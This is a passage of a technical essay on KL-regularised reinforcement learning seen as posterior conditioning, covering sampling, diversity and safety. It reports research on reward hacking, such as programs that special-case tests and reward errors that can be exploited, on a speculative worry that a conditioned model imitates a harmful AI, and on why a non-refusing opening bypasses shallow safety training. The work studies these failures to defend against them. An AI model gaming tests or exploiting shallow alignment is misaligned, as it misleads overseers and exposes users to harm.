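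Their alternative adds high-scoring answers to the prompt before drawing again. If the model can infer the useful style from these answers, its chance of success rises towards 20%, and it needs only about five more draws. Yu and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can do better than the most suitable style allows, while methods that always sample from the original prompt are limited by the mixture. In their experiments, the sequential method consistently outperformed widely used methods.

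The gain comes from changing the prompt, which changes the base distribution, so the output no longer approximates the original σ. The theory also assumes that the reward identifies the best answer. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when N is large, best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can start to select answers that the model mistakenly scores highly.

### Why aim at the posterior?

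Korbak and colleagues value the posterior because it keeps the base model's variety and fluency. They concede that for translation or summarisation a user may want only one output. But a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and methods such as majority voting rely on variation among its answers.

Variety measurably helps when a checker can pick out the successes. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) trained models to write proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step. Their target was the base model conditioned on a correct proof. They approximated it with a family of divergences ranging from KL(σ ‖ q) to KL(q ‖ σ), and measured the chance of success with one attempt and with 256. Models trained near the KL(σ ‖ q) end had the best 256-attempt results of any method compared, while those near the KL(q ‖ σ) end did better with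 a single attempt. These models shared a target, so the differences came from how they approximated it.

### When the target itself has little variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) object in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that σ often has little variety to preserve. When β is small, small differences in reward become large differences in probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a KL coefficient of 0.001, at which a response that scores 0.01 higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight (exp(10)). If the reward is graded, σ may then put almost all its probability on one kind of response.

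If two responses have equal rewards, σ keeps their base-model odds at every β. A correct solution that the base model writes a hundred times less often than another remains a hundred times less likely, however strong the steering. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. They choose a good response a with high base probability as an anchor, and give every other good response y the reward

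r(a) + β log( p0(a) / p0(y) ).

All good responses then have the same probability under the new target. In the example, with β = 0.001, the rarer solution needs only 0.0046 more reward to be as likely as the common one. They report greater diversity without a loss of quality on language and chemistry tasks. The new target discards the base model's preferences among good answers. This helps if those preferences are arbitrary, but hurts if they reflect something the reward model misses, such as clarity.

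Some loss of variety must come from the approximation rather than from the shape of the target σ. Dymetman notes that training with 0-or-1 rewards sometimes makes a model less likely than its base model to solve a problem at least once in many attempts. But σ never gives a correct response less than its base probability, so an exact sampler would do at least as well as the base model with any number of attempts. In Dymetman's toy experiment, training under strong steering collapsed even when the policy could represent the target exactly.

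Researchers disagree about how the direction of the KL penalty affects the variety of a model's answers. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a forward KL penalty produced several styles of solution, while the usual reverse KL penalty produced only one. But GX-Chen and colleagues show that changing the penalty also changes the target, which may still have little variety. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that reverse KL can better preserve a model's earlier knowledge, because training can move towards new high-reward responses without disturbing unrelated ones.

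### Errors in the reward

The posterior is only as good as the reward model that supplies its evidence. Korbak and colleagues point out that reward models have exploitable errors and reflect the choices and backgrounds of the people who label the data. In two studies they cite, annotators agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time, so there may not be a single correct reward to learn.

Users often expect the KL penalty to limit the damage from such errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it may not when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t² under the base model. A policy could raise the chance of a reward above one million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. This adds at least 10 to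 the average reward, with a KL from the base model of only about 0.00015. If the extreme rewards are all due to errors, the responses are no better than before.

In this example, σ doesn't exist, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β and no finite Z can normalise the distribution. A real model with a length limit has finitely many responses, so its Z is finite, but extreme errors can still dominate σ. Conditioning on a high reward has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues prove that, if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value approaches the base model's level as the required reward increases.

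Bounded rewards rule out this failure, and the available evidence on reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, the scores of a 7-billion-parameter reward model were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper bound, the optimal policy's true value grows without limit as β shrinks. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and a bounded reward model can still systematically overrate bad responses, as in the earlier example of the judge.

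### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

Conditioning on evidence keeps every explanation of it, including unwanted ones. Suppose a base model writes a correct program 1% of the time, and 0.5% of the time writes one that only recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. If we condition on passing the tests, an exact sampler will produce the second kind of program a third of the time.

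Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, raise a more speculative concern about very capable models. They treat a language model as a predictor that infers the hidden circumstances behind the text it observes. If we condition the model on a brilliant piece of research, it has to infer who could have written it. For illustration, suppose the model's prior is that an advanced AI writes 0.1% of research texts and humans write the rest. If the AI produces work of this quality half the time and humans do so once in 100,000 texts, the posterior probability of an AI author is 98%. The model would then imitate an AI system, which might have harmful aims.

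Hubinger and colleagues count reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to condition a model, but they are unsure whether models trained with human feedback can be understood as predictors. They consider careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman abilities from predictive models, and they propose choosing conditions that indicate a human wrote the text.

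### How much harm remains?

Even when the reward is accurate, a soft reward tilt makes harmful responses less likely without eliminating them. If every harmful response has a reward Δ lower than that of every good one, the tilt divides the odds of harm by exp(Δ/β). The table uses Δ = 1 and a base model that gives harmful responses 1% of the time.

| β | Odds of harm divided by | Harmful share under σ | Harmful responses per billion |
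|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.37% | 3,700,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.14% | 1,400,000 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.02% | 185,000 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.00005% | 460 |

Whether 0.02% is acceptable depends on the harm and on how many people use the model. In their 2025 work on undesirable outputs, Zhao and colleagues argue that even a one-in-a-million failure rate is a large risk when a model answers billions of queries.

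The usual measures of closeness are not very sensitive to such rare events. At β = 0.25, a sampler within 0.01 of σ in TV could still give harmful responses 1% of the time, as often as the base model. The objective J is just as insensitive. Removing all harmful responses from σ and renormalising would lower J by only about 0.00005, and doubling their share would lower it by even less. A model can therefore be almost optimal on J and still have an unacceptable rate of rare failures.

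Hard conditioning sets the probability of every response that the checker rejects to exactly zero. Weighted samplers preserve this property with any number of particles, as long as they return only accepted responses. But hard conditioning does not remove harmful responses that the checker misses. If the checker misses one harmful response in ten and never rejects a good one, the harmful share falls from 1% to 0.1%, and more sampling cannot reduce it further. A reward model that misses the same responses leaves about 0.12% at β = 0.25, so most of the remaining harm comes from responses it misses, rather than from those it makes less likely but does not exclude.

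### Sampling the failures on purpose

Posterior sampling can also help find rare failures. In RePULSe, a second model samples bad responses and the main model learns to avoid them. Zhao and colleagues illustrated this with DistilGPT2, a small language model, which wrote two tokens after an unfinished sentence. The responses were short enough to calculate the exact probability of producing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress, because the model rarely sampled those words any more. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

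In the larger experiments, RePULSe achieved its better trade-off with the same number of samples as the other methods. Half of its samples came from the second model, so the main model received only half as many updates. RePULSe also appeared to resist adversarial prompts better, but that test covered only ten prompts.

The advantage depended on training the models nearly to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which required longer training, RePULSe fell well behind baselines that made twice as many updates. The reward model also defined which responses counted as bad, so the measured improvement doesn't include failures it didn't detect. Zhao and colleagues warn that the second model learns to be harmful and that a capable version could be dangerous if someone released or stole it.

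### Why safety training often changes only the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, token by token, on harmful answers. The next-token distributions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. Safe responses usually began with a standard refusal, and the base models also tended to continue safely after such an opening. With no fixed opening, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of harmful requests. When its response had to start with a refusal, the rate was between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. A safety-trained model that doesn't refuse in its first few tokens may therefore behave much like its base model.

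Look-ahead explains why the first tokens matter so much. Suppose the base model begins by refusing a harmful request 10% of the time and by complying the other 90%. Its responses end safely 98% of the time after a refusal and 2% of the time after it starts to comply. Conditioning on a safe response raises the probability of a refusal from 10% to 84%. After a refusal, the exact rule changes almost nothing, because nearly every continuation is already safe. The remaining KL from the base model is −log 0.98, or 0.02 nats.

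But look-ahead doesn't explain why the later tokens change so little after a bad opening. In that case, the exact posterior differs greatly from the base model, by 3.9 nats (−log 0.02), because it must shift probability toward safe endings. A model that matched σ at every prefix would recover from the bad opening.

Training does little to teach a model this recovery. If a trained model starts to comply only once in a million responses, and rewards are between 0 and 1, behaving like the base model after that lowers J by at most one millionth. Qi and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses and so seldom penalises what follows a harmful opening. Supervised examples have a similar gap, because people rarely write an answer that begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal.

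Later work traces the effect to the training updates. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence everything after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that updates concentrate on early positions and leave later ones close to the base model.

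Training can increase the difference from the base model at later tokens. Qi and colleagues did this by adding examples in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal, which often made the model harder to misuse. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before it decides how to respond. The change from the untrained model extends across the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards.
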